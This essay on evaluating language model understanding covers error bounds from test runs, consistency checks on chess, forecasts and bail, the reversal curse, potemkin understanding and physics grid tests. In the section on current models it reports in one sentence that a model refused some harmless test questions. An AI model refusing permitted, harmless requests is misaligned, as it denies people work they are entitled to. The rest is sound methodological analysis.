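The calculation is simple when a model makes no mistakes at all. Let $p$ be the probability that it answers a random question from the scope wrongly. The probability that it answers $n$ independently drawn questions correctly is $(1-p)^n$. A tester working at 95% confidence rules out every value of $p$ that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The largest value she can't rule out satisfies

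$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 300 correct answers out of 300, the error rate is at most about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 questions, all answered correctly, and lowering it to 0.05% takes about 6,000. By Leyton-Brown and Shoham's figures, 1,000 questions with no ridiculous answers give a bound of 0.3%, but three ridiculous answers raise it to 0.94%.

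The bound applies only to questions drawn in the same way as the test questions. Suppose the island has many more towns, and the tester draws her 300 questions from those that tourists send to the information office. Of these, 199 in 200 are about neighbouring towns. A model with the partial rules from earlier gets every neighbouring pair right, and suppose it gets all other pairs wrong. It has a 22% chance of answering all 300 questions correctly ($0.995^{300} \approx 0.22$). If it does, the tester's conclusion is true, because the model's error rate on tourists' questions is 0.5%. But a surveyor who asks only about distant pairs will get a wrong answer every time.

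The number of independent questions also matters. If a test contains 30 questions in ten wordings each, a model that has memorised 30 facts could answer all 300 correctly.

A large pool of questions makes memorisation less useful. In *True understanding comes from passing exams*, Armstrong (2017) proposed using such a pool to check whether an AI has really explained something to a person. The person answers one question from a set far too big to memorise. The set also contains the negation of every question, so always answering "no" is right only half the time. One question is enough to give the AI a reason to teach well, because the person's chance of passing equals their accuracy over the whole set, but a tester needs more questions to measure that accuracy. A commenter worried that someone might memorise a compact code for producing the answers and pass without understanding them.

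### When an explanation can replace questions

Teachers ask pupils to show their working partly because a correct method covers many questions at once. Leyton-Brown and Shoham give the example of a scope that is half multiplication and half literature. If the system states exactly how it multiplies, and the procedure is correct, the tester can use all her questions on literature. Her remaining uncertainty then affects only half of the total. Halving the uncertainty about an average normally takes four times as many questions, so she needs only a quarter as many as she would if she drew them from the whole scope. For ridiculous answers, where the bound is inversely proportional to the number of questions $n$, she needs about half as many.

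An explanation counts only if it is an unambiguous procedure, such as a piece of code, an equation or a named table. Leyton-Brown and Shoham show why with a conversation from November 2023. They told ChatGPT that event B happened during A, and that C started after A did and ended before B did, then asked whether B or C started first. The information doesn't determine the answer. ChatGPT gave a step-by-step explanation that B started first and, when they questioned this, another that C did.

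Even with a proper procedure, the saving assumes that the system really used it and will apply it reliably to every question it covers. The second assumption is doubtful, at least for small models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic questions that most people find easy. They counted 132 failures to carry out a simple text procedure, most of them by the smallest models. In 42 of these, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer. Models can similarly define a concept correctly and then misapply it.

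### Predicting one answer from others

*Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency* (Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues, 2022) starts from the question of whether a model that answers "yes" to "Are mountains tall?" knows what a mountain is. It measures how well a model's answers to background questions predict whether it will get a main question right. Accuracy across a scope doesn't show whether a model's correct answers go together with such background knowledge.

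The main questions came from CommonsenseQA, a collection of everyday questions with five possible answers each. The background facts came from ConceptNet, a large network of everyday concepts joined by relations such as "part of" and "used for". For each main question, the researchers found every pair of concepts in the question and its options that ConceptNet links directly by one of 14 relations. They then turned each link into a yes-or-no question, such as "Are clothes used for wearing?" A background fact doesn't have to help answer the main question. For example, "Trees grow on mountains" counts as background to a question about whether peaks rise above the tree line because it involves the same concepts.

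All of the facts in ConceptNet are supposed to be true, so a model that always said "yes" would get full marks, and some of the smaller models came close to doing that. The researchers therefore paired each fact with a false one by swapping its second concept for a random common word. This produced questions such as "Is the ocean made of uncomfortableness?". The background score for a main question is

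$$S_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of true facts accepted} + \text{share of false facts rejected}).$$

They then ranked the main questions by background score and computed the average precision, which is high if the questions the model answered correctly are near the top. For example, suppose the model answered two of four main questions correctly. If those two rank first and third, the precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/3 at the third, which average to 0.83. If they rank third and fourth, the precision is 1/3 and 2/4, which average to 0.42.

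Sahu and colleagues tested ten models with between 125 million and 66 billion weights, all tiny or obsolete by today's standards. The models showed moderate conceptual consistency, which generally increased with size, although the largest did no better than one with 30 billion weights. Some of the increase may be an artefact. Even if the background scores predicted nothing, average precision would roughly equal the share of main questions the model got right, and the larger models got more right.

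The idea is still useful for the island because a model with a map bases all its answers about C on one position. Those answers should tend to be right or wrong together, unlike answers stored separately in a table. But the answers could also be correlated because some towns are famous and appear often in the training text, so a tester would need to compare towns that appear about equally often.

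### Answers that can't all be true

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put the second use of related questions in a general form. They look for a condition $P$ on questions and a condition $Q$ on answers such that, whenever the questions satisfy $P$, the true answers must satisfy $Q$. A model $f$ is consistent with respect to the pair if

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \implies Q(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)).$$

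For the three towns, $P$ is that the questions ask for the three sides of one triangle, and $Q$ is that no answer is greater than the sum of the other two (the triangle inequality). The answers 3, 4 and 8 km violate $Q$, so no map fits them.

Such a check gives a minimum number of errors. If 9% of a model's triples break the rule, and no two triples share a question, at least 3% of its answers are wrong. A tester can work this out without knowing any of the correct distances. A random sample with known answers gives a maximum instead.

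Passing the check establishes much less. The partial rules give 3, 4 and 7 km, which is wrong for this island but would be right if the three towns lay in a straight line. More questions can expose the error. If the model's answers also put B due east of A and C due north of B, the angle at B is a right angle and the third distance must be 5 km. But a model that doubles every distance would give 6, 8 and 10 km and all the right directions. Its answers would fit together, and only a measurement of the real island would show that they are false.

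Checking triangles also misses some contradictions. Suppose a model says that three towns are all 2 km from one another and that a fourth is 1.1 km from each of them. Any three of these towns could form a triangle. But the only point equally far from the first three towns is their centre, which is about 1.15 km from each, so the four towns can't be on one flat map. To be sure of catching this kind of contradiction, a tester has to try to reconstruct the whole map from the answers.

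### Chess, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues designed their checks for cases where nobody knows the right answers, such as chess, where the best programs are much stronger than any human. No person can say exactly how good a complicated position is, but the rules guarantee that certain positions are equally good. Rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. Swapping the two players' pieces makes no difference either, as long as everything else, including whose turn it is, is swapped too. If a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it.

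The researchers ran these checks on Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). For 200,000 random positions without pawns, Leela's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. For 400,000 positions from a database of games, swapping the players changed the rating by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of cases. The rare failures could be serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after Black played the move Leela had recommended.

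Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that evolved positions to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random sampling did. A model can therefore do very well on random questions and still have weaknesses that a deliberate search will find. These failures are weak grounds for concluding that Leela has no valid representation of chess positions, but they do show that its ratings are not valid for every legal position.

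Fluri and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on questions about future events. They scored each contradiction from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong. The table gives the share of cases with a strong contradiction.

| Check | What has to hold | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
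| Paraphrase | Different wordings of a question get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Some quantities can only move one way, such as a world record over the years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | Two ways of computing the probability that both of two events happen agree | 68.6% | 58.8% |

In the negation check, a strong contradiction means the model's two probabilities add up to more than 120% or less than 80%. At least one of them must then be off by more than 10 percentage points, whatever the correct probabilities are.

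Under Bayes' rule, $P(A \mid B)\,P(B)$ must equal $P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$, because both are the probability that events $A$ and $B$ both happen. Suppose a model gives $A$ a probability of 50% and $B$ 40%, but gives $A$ 90% if $B$ happens and $B$ 50% if $A$ happens. The two products are then 36% and 25%, when they should be equal. GPT-4's result on this check isn't directly comparable with its other results, which look much better, because the score here is the square root of the difference between the two products. A difference of just 4 percentage points is therefore enough to reach the threshold of 0.2.

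The third subject was law. GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 real suspects, and to versions of them with better or worse criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), it denied bail to the original suspect but granted it when the record was worse. Fluri and colleagues think the model did better here than on forecasts because each suspect was described by only a few features, so it could follow a simple rule. A simple rule can be consistent but still bad, since a judge who denied everyone bail would always pass this check.

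An older model that predicted violations of the European Convention on Human Rights seemed stable when researchers reworded a random fact of a case. But when they reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped.

### Contradictions from chance and wording

A language model usually chooses tokens partly at random, so it can contradict itself when asked exactly the same question twice. To separate the effect of randomness from other causes, Fluri and colleagues took the median of several answers, and in one experiment they repeated questions word for word. Randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong contradictions they had found with paraphrases.

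Rounding can also produce contradictions. Suppose a model's map has A and B 3.4 km apart, B and C 4.4 km apart, and A and C 7.7 km apart. These distances form a possible triangle, but rounding them to the nearest kilometre gives 3, 4 and 8, and 8 is more than 3 plus 4. The tester should ask for one or two decimal places before concluding that there is no map, and should always ask for straight-line distances. If the model gives the first two distances in a straight line and the third by a winding road, all three may be true and still not form a triangle.

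Even careful researchers can write paraphrases that aren't equivalent. One of Fluri and colleagues' examples asks whether the share of Cavendish bananas in global exports will fall below 50% by 2035, and its paraphrase asks about the Cavendish's contribution to worldwide banana exports. The first question, read literally, could be about exports of all goods, in which case the share is already far below 50%. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand but acknowledge that some unsound ones may remain.

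The opposite danger is that a model makes its answers agree without having a coherent representation of the object. If all three distances come up in one conversation, it can fit the third answer to the first two. Asking for each distance in a separate conversation prevents this. Instructions can also make answers agree on one check without making them more coherent overall. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer the two together, strong contradictions on the negation check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But they rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on the paraphrase check and didn't fall on the Bayes' rule check. If the instructions had given GPT-4 a more coherent view of the future, results on those checks should have improved too.

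### The reversal curse, then and now

The best-known failure to connect related answers is the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues described in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name her son when given her name. It was right 79% of the time when asked for a celebrity's parent, but 33% of the time when given the parent and asked for the child. They proposed that this happens because a model trained on "A is B" doesn't automatically infer "B is A".

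The reversal curse no longer looks like a fundamental limit of models that predict text from left to right, though many researchers thought it was. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a small model's success on reversed facts from nearly zero to 50% by changing only its training data. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that the failure comes from the order of words in training, not from an inability to learn that relations such as "parent of" and "child of" are inverses. When the training data included both orders, accuracy in the two directions was almost the same.

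Large models still have some trouble reversing facts from ordinary training text. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They did worse on questions that reversed the order of the original text than on questions that followed it, but not when the questions were multiple-choice.

A reversed question often seems to fail because the model can't retrieve the fact, not because the fact is missing. Calderon and colleagues tested whether a fact was stored by showing the model the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it and checking whether the model could complete the passage. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. The researchers counted a fact as *known* only if the model was right more than half the time on each of four questions, two in each direction. The same models failed to recall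 25–33% of the facts when they answered without reasoning first. Reasoning first let models recall 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

The reversal curse remains severe for new facts that a model learns in only one direction, written "A > B". The training fixes that Coda-Forno and colleagues compared depend on making the model predict A at least some of the time. When training never required this, accuracy in the reverse direction fell to 0% on all three benchmarks where the researchers could test it. The problem concerns facts stored in the weights, and models are much more flexible with facts in the prompt.

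A tester also has to check that the reversed statement follows from the original. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B isn't always valid, and that a fair test needs the correct inverse relation. On the island, the nearest town to C is B, which is 4 km away, but the nearest town to B is A, which is 3 km away. A model that inferred "the nearest town to B is C" from "the nearest town to C is B" would therefore be wrong.

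### Current models on easy questions

The most recent models rarely get easy questions wrong, but they still do so often enough to matter to anyone who needs every answer to be right. Kelly and colleagues wrote 136 families of four questions that test the same skill but differ in names, order or layout. One family asks the model to count objects in a picture, such as the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. The answers within a family can differ, so the researchers needed to know the right answer to each question.

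They ran every question six times. If a model is right on $c$ of the six runs, the probability that four runs picked from the six are all right is

$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}.$$

This measure is stricter than single-try accuracy. A model that is right on five runs out of six scores 83% for a single try but 5/15, or 33%, for four in a row. Multiplying the scores for the four questions in a family gives the probability that all 16 answers are right.

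The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their probability of getting a whole family right 16 times out of 16 averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The difference was larger for lower-ranked models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% to 63.0%, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

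If errors were spread randomly across questions, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The leading models did much better because their errors were concentrated in a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and half from questions that it got wrong on only some runs. Only the second half can be explained by randomness in how the model's words are chosen.

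Some of the errors weren't random. Among the top 12 models, most question families with any failures had them on just one of the four questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, but there were hardly any failures on the other three questions. Correct answers to three closely related questions are therefore weaker evidence about the fourth than they would be if all four answers came from the same general ability.

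Kelly and colleagues conclude that the models usually have the ability to do these tasks but don't use it consistently. Part of their evidence is that the top models nearly always got at least one of the 16 answers right, but someone guessing with a one in five chance of being right on each answer would do that 97% of the time. Stronger evidence is that failing one question in a family only weakly predicted failing the others, whereas a model that lacked the skill would tend to fail them all.

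These percentages don't measure performance in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong and where a wrong answer would look absurd to a person. People answered 91% of questions correctly when given one from each family, but nobody measured how often a person would get all 16 questions in a family right.

The results bear on a worry that Leyton-Brown and Shoham raised about their own framework, which is that a tester may leave out questions because they seem too obvious to ask. They weren't sure how serious this was, since a system that lacked such basic knowledge would arguably fail on harder questions too. The models in this test include some of the strongest at mathematics and programming, yet they still give wrong answers that look ridiculous, so their success on hard questions evidently didn't guarantee success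 on easy ones.

The cause of an error also affects what we can infer from it about a model's understanding. About 73% of the wrong answers were visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where something was in a picture. A model that makes such a mistake may still understand counting. When Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high reasoning effort, its score for whole families rose only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks, compared with a rise from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic ones. The weights were the same at both settings, so at low effort the model was failing mathematical questions it was already capable of answering.

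## When a model defines a concept correctly and misapplies it

A model can also state a fact correctly when asked and contradict it elsewhere. Early testers of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gave it a list to continue. Each line stated that a woman died on Friday the 5th and that she went to work at the office on one of the days from Monday the 1st to that Friday. The last line repeated her death and broke off after "On Saturday the 6th". GPT-3 gave a probability of more than 99.7% to the continuation that she went to work at the office. The testers then asked it directly whether people who die can go to work at the office, and it answered that there was no evidence that they do.

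When the testers deleted every mention of the death from the list except the first, the probability that she went to work fell to about 43%. In 34% of cases, GPT-3 now wrote that she was found dead, and in 11% that she died, a day after her actual death. In another 11%, she stayed at home or didn't go to work, apparently because it was Saturday. The testers concluded that repeating the sentence, responding to the death and responding to the weekend were competing patterns. Mentioning the death in every line had strengthened the repetition so much that it outweighed the response to the death.

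One reader objected that GPT-3 had learned to predict how text on the internet continues, and that a text with this much repetition looks like a poem or a joke. The reader would have given the woman a 30–50% chance of going to work. This is a good objection, but it doesn't explain a probability as high as 99.7%. Another reader suggested changing the date of death to Sunday the 7th. If GPT-3's output still had the woman found dead on Saturday, it would be reacting to the word "died" rather than to the date of her death.

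GPT-3 also failed a plainly worded puzzle, and that failure is harder to explain as the continuation of a strange text. The puzzle placed it in the middle of a three-by-three grid, facing north, with treasure behind it and to its left. The right commands are S and W. GPT-3 answered with all four compass directions, then with N and S after a hint that it needed only two. Today's assistants have had much more training in answering questions, but the objection still applies to them. A tester who claims that a model understands something in ordinary use should test it with ordinary requests.

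### Exams designed around human mistakes

A teacher who hears a pupil define a haiku correctly will usually assume the pupil can recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains when this kind of inference is justified and why it may fail for a model.

Let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An *interpretation* of the concept is a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \{0,1\}$ that marks each piece as valid (1) or invalid (0). There is one correct interpretation, $f^*$, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people can have. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions $S$ such that

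$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f = f^*.$$

In other words, nobody who misunderstands the concept gets every question in the keystone right.

Suppose people have only three ideas of what a haiku is: three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables (the correct one), three lines of 5, 8 and 5, or any three lines at all. Only people with the correct idea would say that a 5-8-5 poem isn't a haiku, so this one poem is enough to test whether a person understands the concept, which makes it a keystone. But a model that classifies nothing as a haiku would also answer correctly, and so would one that classifies only 4-7-5 poems as haikus. Mancoridis and colleagues say a model has *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages, when it gets the keystone right but interprets the concept wrongly. Each question it would then get wrong is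 a potemkin.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* concludes that keystones are valid tests of models if $\mathcal{F}_l = \mathcal{F}_h$, where $\mathcal{F}_l$ is the set of interpretations of a concept that models can have and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set that people can have. This condition is stronger than necessary. It is enough that $\mathcal{F}_l \subseteq \mathcal{F}_h$, meaning that models misunderstand the concept only in ways that people do. The definition of a keystone guarantees that any interpretation in $\mathcal{F}_h$ that agrees with the correct interpretation $f^*$ on the keystone is $f^*$. If $\mathcal{F}_l \subseteq \mathcal{F}_h$, the same guarantee covers every interpretation a model can have.

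Even the weaker condition isn't strictly necessary. An exam can still work when models have misunderstandings that no person has, as long as it detects them. If the tester adds a real 5-7-5 haiku, the model that rejects everything and the model that expects 4-7-5 both fail. That haiku would be redundant in an exam for people, and a keystone leaves out such questions because it is by definition as small as possible. An exam for models should probably include them.

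No finite exam can catch every conceivable misunderstanding, so the tester has to assume something about the mistakes models make. Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge that without such an assumption, a model's score is evidence only of how it would perform on questions drawn in the same way.

### Define, then classify, write and edit

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues treated a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models were Llama-3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. Their definitions were correct 94.2% of the time.

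The researchers then gave the models three kinds of task and counted failures only for concepts that the model had defined correctly.

| Task | Example | Answers collected | Reported failure rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Is this pair of words a slant rhyme? | 2,030 | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate | Write an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and the word "gravity" | 224 | 0.40 | 40% |
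| Edit | Fill the gap in this poem to make it a haiku | 791 | 0.40 | 40% |

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it used "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out", though it seemed to recognise, when asked, that the two words don't rhyme. In another example, it stated the triangle inequality, then gave an impossible length for the third side of a triangle whose other sides are 7 and 2. The length had to be between 5 and 9.

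The last two columns of the table differ for classification because the researchers doubled the error rate. A model that guesses between "yes" and "no" will be wrong half the time, so after doubling, a score of 1 means no better than guessing. A critic on the forum LessWrong argued that this inflates the numbers, halved all three and arrived at 28%, 20% and 20%. The 28% for classification is right, but the other two figures are too low, because the researchers doubled only the classification scores. They state this in their note to the table, and the results for individual subjects confirm it. Each model generated one example for each of the nine game theory concepts, and GPT-4o's reported failure rate was 0.78, or seven out of nine. If that score had been doubled, GPT-4o would have failed three and a half times, which is impossible. The same check works for editing, where Gemini's rate on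 the 11 biases was 0.09, or one out of 11.

Even after this correction, the results show that a good definition was a poor guide to how well these models could use a concept. In a further analysis, Mancoridis and colleagues counted a model as understanding a concept if it also answered ten classification questions correctly. Models met this standard for 19% of the concepts they had defined correctly. The figure rose to 40% when they also had to answer four other classification questions correctly first. The researchers call this improvement modest, but the extra questions made the test about twice as informative. Even 19% is far above the roughly 4% expected if a model got each question wrong 28% of the time at random. The failures therefore probably cluster, with models handling some concepts well and others badly.

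### What the failures are failures of

Some of the tasks require more than an understanding of the concept. In a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, players choose their actions at random, with probabilities that give neither player a reason to change. The models had to invent a game in which one player's equilibrium probability for an action was a given number $p$. This probability depends on the *other* player's payoffs, because the other player must be equally happy with either response:

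$$p\,a + (1-p)\,c = p\,b + (1-p)\,d.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the other player's payoffs from the two responses if the first player takes the action, and $c$ and $d$ are the payoffs if not. For $p = 0.3$, the payoffs 8, 1, 2 and 5 work, since both sides of the equation equal 3.8. A student who can define the equilibrium correctly may not know how to construct one, and a model may make a mistake in the algebra. Gemini and Qwen failed all nine game theory generation tasks, while Claude failed none of the tasks that asked it to write examples of psychological biases.

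The correct labels for the biases are open to dispute. For example, models had to judge whether a Reddit poster was catastrophising, and the researchers compared their answers with the majority view of three psychologists. Six of the seven models had their worst classification results on this subject. DeepSeek-R1 was wrong about 9% of the time in game theory, where a calculation can settle the answer, and about 41% of the time on biases, though some of those errors may be reasonable disagreement with the psychologists.

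The more serious criticism is that nobody gave the tasks to people. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that a person who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes. Their argument is convincing for "out" and "soft", but much less so for a game with a prescribed equilibrium. The LessWrong critic also points out that students memorise definitions and standard problems and pass exams without understanding much. Someone can recite "5-7-5" and be bad at counting syllables. If so, a definition isn't a keystone even for people, and the framework has no method for proving that any particular set of questions is one.

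These objections affect two of the paper's claims differently. The claim that a model's definition overstates its ability to use a concept requires only results from models, and it is well supported, at least for the models tested. The claim that no human would combine these right and wrong answers also requires results from people, and it is mostly conjecture.

Even the first claim doesn't show that the models lacked a valid representation of the concepts. Separate mechanisms may produce the definition and the example, or the model may represent the concept well and fail at something else the task requires, such as counting syllables. A failure does rule out the broad claim that the model reliably uses the concept across definitions, examples and edits.

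### Models marking their own answers

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether the models had a wrong but stable idea of each concept or one that changed between queries. They had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each of the 32 concepts. In a separate query, they asked the same model whether each piece of text was an example. For example, a model contradicts itself if it generates "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme and then answers that they are not one.

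The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases, which the paper doubles to give an incoherence score of 0.22. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and o3-mini less than 2%. In game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 52% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. Such a model doesn't have a single interpretation $f$, so it doesn't fit the framework's description of a model with one mistaken rule.

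This is a logical consistency check applied to a concept, and a model can pass it by making the same mistake twice. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself only 2% of the time, but when people or programs marked its examples in the main experiment, 39% were wrong. Claude showed almost the opposite pattern, with the lowest failure rate in writing examples (23%) and one of the highest incoherence scores. The two experiments used different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a more consistent model isn't necessarily more accurate.

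The researchers then extended the idea to MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. When a model got a question right, it wrote and answered five related questions, then graded its answers. It also had to insert a subtle error into each answer and grade the altered version. The researchers counted a potemkin whenever the model's grade differed from the expected one. The average rate was 0.62, which they describe as a lower bound on the true rate.

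For the unaltered answers, their argument is that any disagreement reveals a mistake. If the model rejects its own answer, either the answer was wrong or the rejection was. Cases where the model gives a wrong answer and then accepts it go uncounted, so the true rate can only be higher. In symbols,

$$P(\text{exactly one of answer and grade is wrong}) \le P(\text{at least one is wrong}).$$

The bound is correct, but it applies to how often the model makes a mistake in either answering or marking, not to how often its answers are wrong. In the paper's example, a model imagines meeting someone who says, "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers." It answers that the two people are third cousins, then marks this wrong. The mistake is in the marking, because the brothers are the two people's great-grandfathers, and the great-grandchildren of two brothers are third cousins.

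The argument also assumes that every question has a clear answer and that every mistake comes from a misunderstanding. The model writes the questions itself, and some may be ambiguous. As a grader, it is instructed to accept an answer only if the reasoning is also completely correct, so it could fairly reject a right answer because of a careless step in the explanation.

The argument fails for the altered answers. Their expected grade is "incorrect", but the model's change may have been too subtle to make the answer wrong, or may have accidentally corrected a wrong answer. If the model then grades the altered answer as correct, the grade is accurate but still counts as a potemkin. The model has failed to introduce an error, which is at most indirect evidence about its grasp of the concept.

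Doubling the rate causes a further problem. The models gave unexpected grades 31% of the time. Even if 31% were a valid lower bound on the share of cases with a mistake, 62% wouldn't be, because the true share could be exactly 31%. Consider a model that answers every question perfectly, plants every error successfully and approves everything it grades. It gives the expected grade for all the unaltered answers and none of the altered ones, so half its grades are unexpected and its score after doubling is 1.0. Treated as a lower bound, that score would mean that the model's understanding is as bad as possible, although all its answers are right. Gemini, with a score of 0.86, and Llama and Qwen, with 0.82, may have been somewhat like this, but we can't tell because the published table doesn't separate the two halves of the test.

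An over-lenient grader could also explain why o3-mini almost never contradicted itself about examples of concepts but scored 0.66 on the exam questions, which puzzled the LessWrong critic. Finding a subtle error in a page of reasoning can be hard even for someone who understands the subject, and it is harder than rejecting a poem that obviously isn't a haiku.

A model can be better at answering questions than at checking answers, or the reverse. *UQ* (2025), a study of models on unsolved questions, compared how accurately models answered with how accurately they judged another model's answers. The gap between the two tended to grow as models became more capable, although the trend was noisy. The better answerer wasn't always the better judge; for instance, OpenAI's o3 was a stronger judge than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

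A model may also seem to contradict itself when it merely prefers one correct answer to another. Suppose somebody asks for a town on the island within 4 km of B, and both A and C are right. A model might name A 90% of the time because A is better known and still consistently judge both answers to be correct. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) derives how the probability of giving an answer should relate to the probability of judging it correct in a rational agent. It corrects for such preferences by subtracting a measure of how likely the model is to give the same answer when asked for an *incorrect* one. If the model names A simply because A is well known, it will often name A then too. Training models to make their corrected scores agree with their judgements raised the correlation between the two by up to 27 percentage points over the best earlier method.

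### Physics in coloured grids

*The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* (2025) compares models with humans, which the potemkin study does not. Emily Bender and colleagues coined the term "stochastic parrot" in 2021 for systems that repeat words according to their correlations without understanding them. The paper's test, PhysiCo, covers 52 concepts from school physics, such as gravity, buoyancy and inertia, and presents each in words and in pictures.

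The models did very well when tested in words. GPT-3.5 picked the right concept from four options 97.3% of the time, and GPT-4 95.0%, when given a Wikipedia definition with the concept's name blanked out. Human markers found no factual errors about the physics in the descriptions the two models wrote themselves.

The other half of the test uses grids of coloured squares. Each problem shows three pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the model must choose which of four concepts they illustrate. For gravity, an object might fall to the ground like an apple from a tree. Annotators drew two sets of these problems. They selected a third set from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a well-known collection of grid puzzles, choosing puzzles that reminded them of a physical concept. Some models received the grids as pictures and others as tables of numbers.

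| | New grids, first set | New grids, second set | ARC grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0% | 89.5% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o (pictures) | 52.3% | 45.2% | 36.5% |
| o1 (pictures) | 53.0% | 42.5% | 34.5% |
| o3-mini (numbers) | 46.0% | 46.5% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (numbers) | 41.5% | 29.5% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4 (numbers) | 41.3% | 28.2% | 38.3% |
| GPT-3.5 (numbers) | 26.5% | 24.4% | 30.0% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

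GPT-3.5 was slightly better than GPT-4 at recognising definitions but scored close to chance on the grids. Testing only the definitions would not have revealed the models' difference on the grids.

Misreading the grids may explain part of the gap between the models and people, but it can't account for all of it. The researchers asked GPT-4o to describe the objects in 60 pairs of grids and what had changed, and it was completely right for 86.7% of the pairs. Each problem contains three pairs, so if errors are independent, GPT-4o would misread at least one pair in about 35% of problems. If it had guessed on all of those problems and matched people on the rest, it would have scored about 69% on the first set, not 52%.

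Two attempts to make the format more familiar didn't help either. Showing GPT-4 nine solved problems about other concepts lowered its score on the first set from 41.3% to 32.8%. Training Mistral and Llama-3 on large numbers of grids made almost no difference, though both models were small and had started near chance.

In the test most relevant to stated knowledge, GPT-4o described each of the four concepts before choosing one. It scored 46.0% on the first set with its own descriptions available, compared with 52.3% without them. Evidently, it could produce the right description and still be unable to connect it to the grids.

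The paper's conclusion that the models are stochastic parrots about physics goes too far, because the problems require a model to find what three pairs of grids have in common as well as to know some physics. DeepSeek-R1 often tried to work out a rule that would predict each "after" grid exactly. ARC puzzles have such rules, but most of the new grids don't, which probably explains why R1 scored 55.0% on the ARC puzzles and 29.5% on the new grids. A model that fails on the new grids might still correctly calculate how long a stone takes to fall. The results are evidence against a claim that the model understands gravity in whatever form it appears, but they provide little evidence about a claim limited to ordinary physics problems.

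### Newer models

All the models in these two studies are now out of date, and no one appears to have published a rerun of the potemkin benchmark on models released in 2026, so its failure rates don't establish how often current models fail.

*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) is a smaller test of whether models apply the principles they state, and it includes a somewhat newer model. It used games in which competing sellers choose where to locate. With ordinary prompting, GPT-4.1-mini stated the right principle in 29.6% of cases and never acted on it correctly. GPT-5-mini stated it in 37.0% and made the right move in 18.5%. Under one of the alternative prompts, both of GPT-5-mini's figures were 25.9%, and the paper concludes that the gap had closed. But its table still lists a gap of 14.8% for that prompt. These figures are consistent if GPT-5-mini stated the principle but made the wrong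 move in 14.8% of cases, and made the right move without stating the principle in another 14.8%. Equal averages can therefore hide many mismatches, so a tester has to compare what a model says and does case by case.

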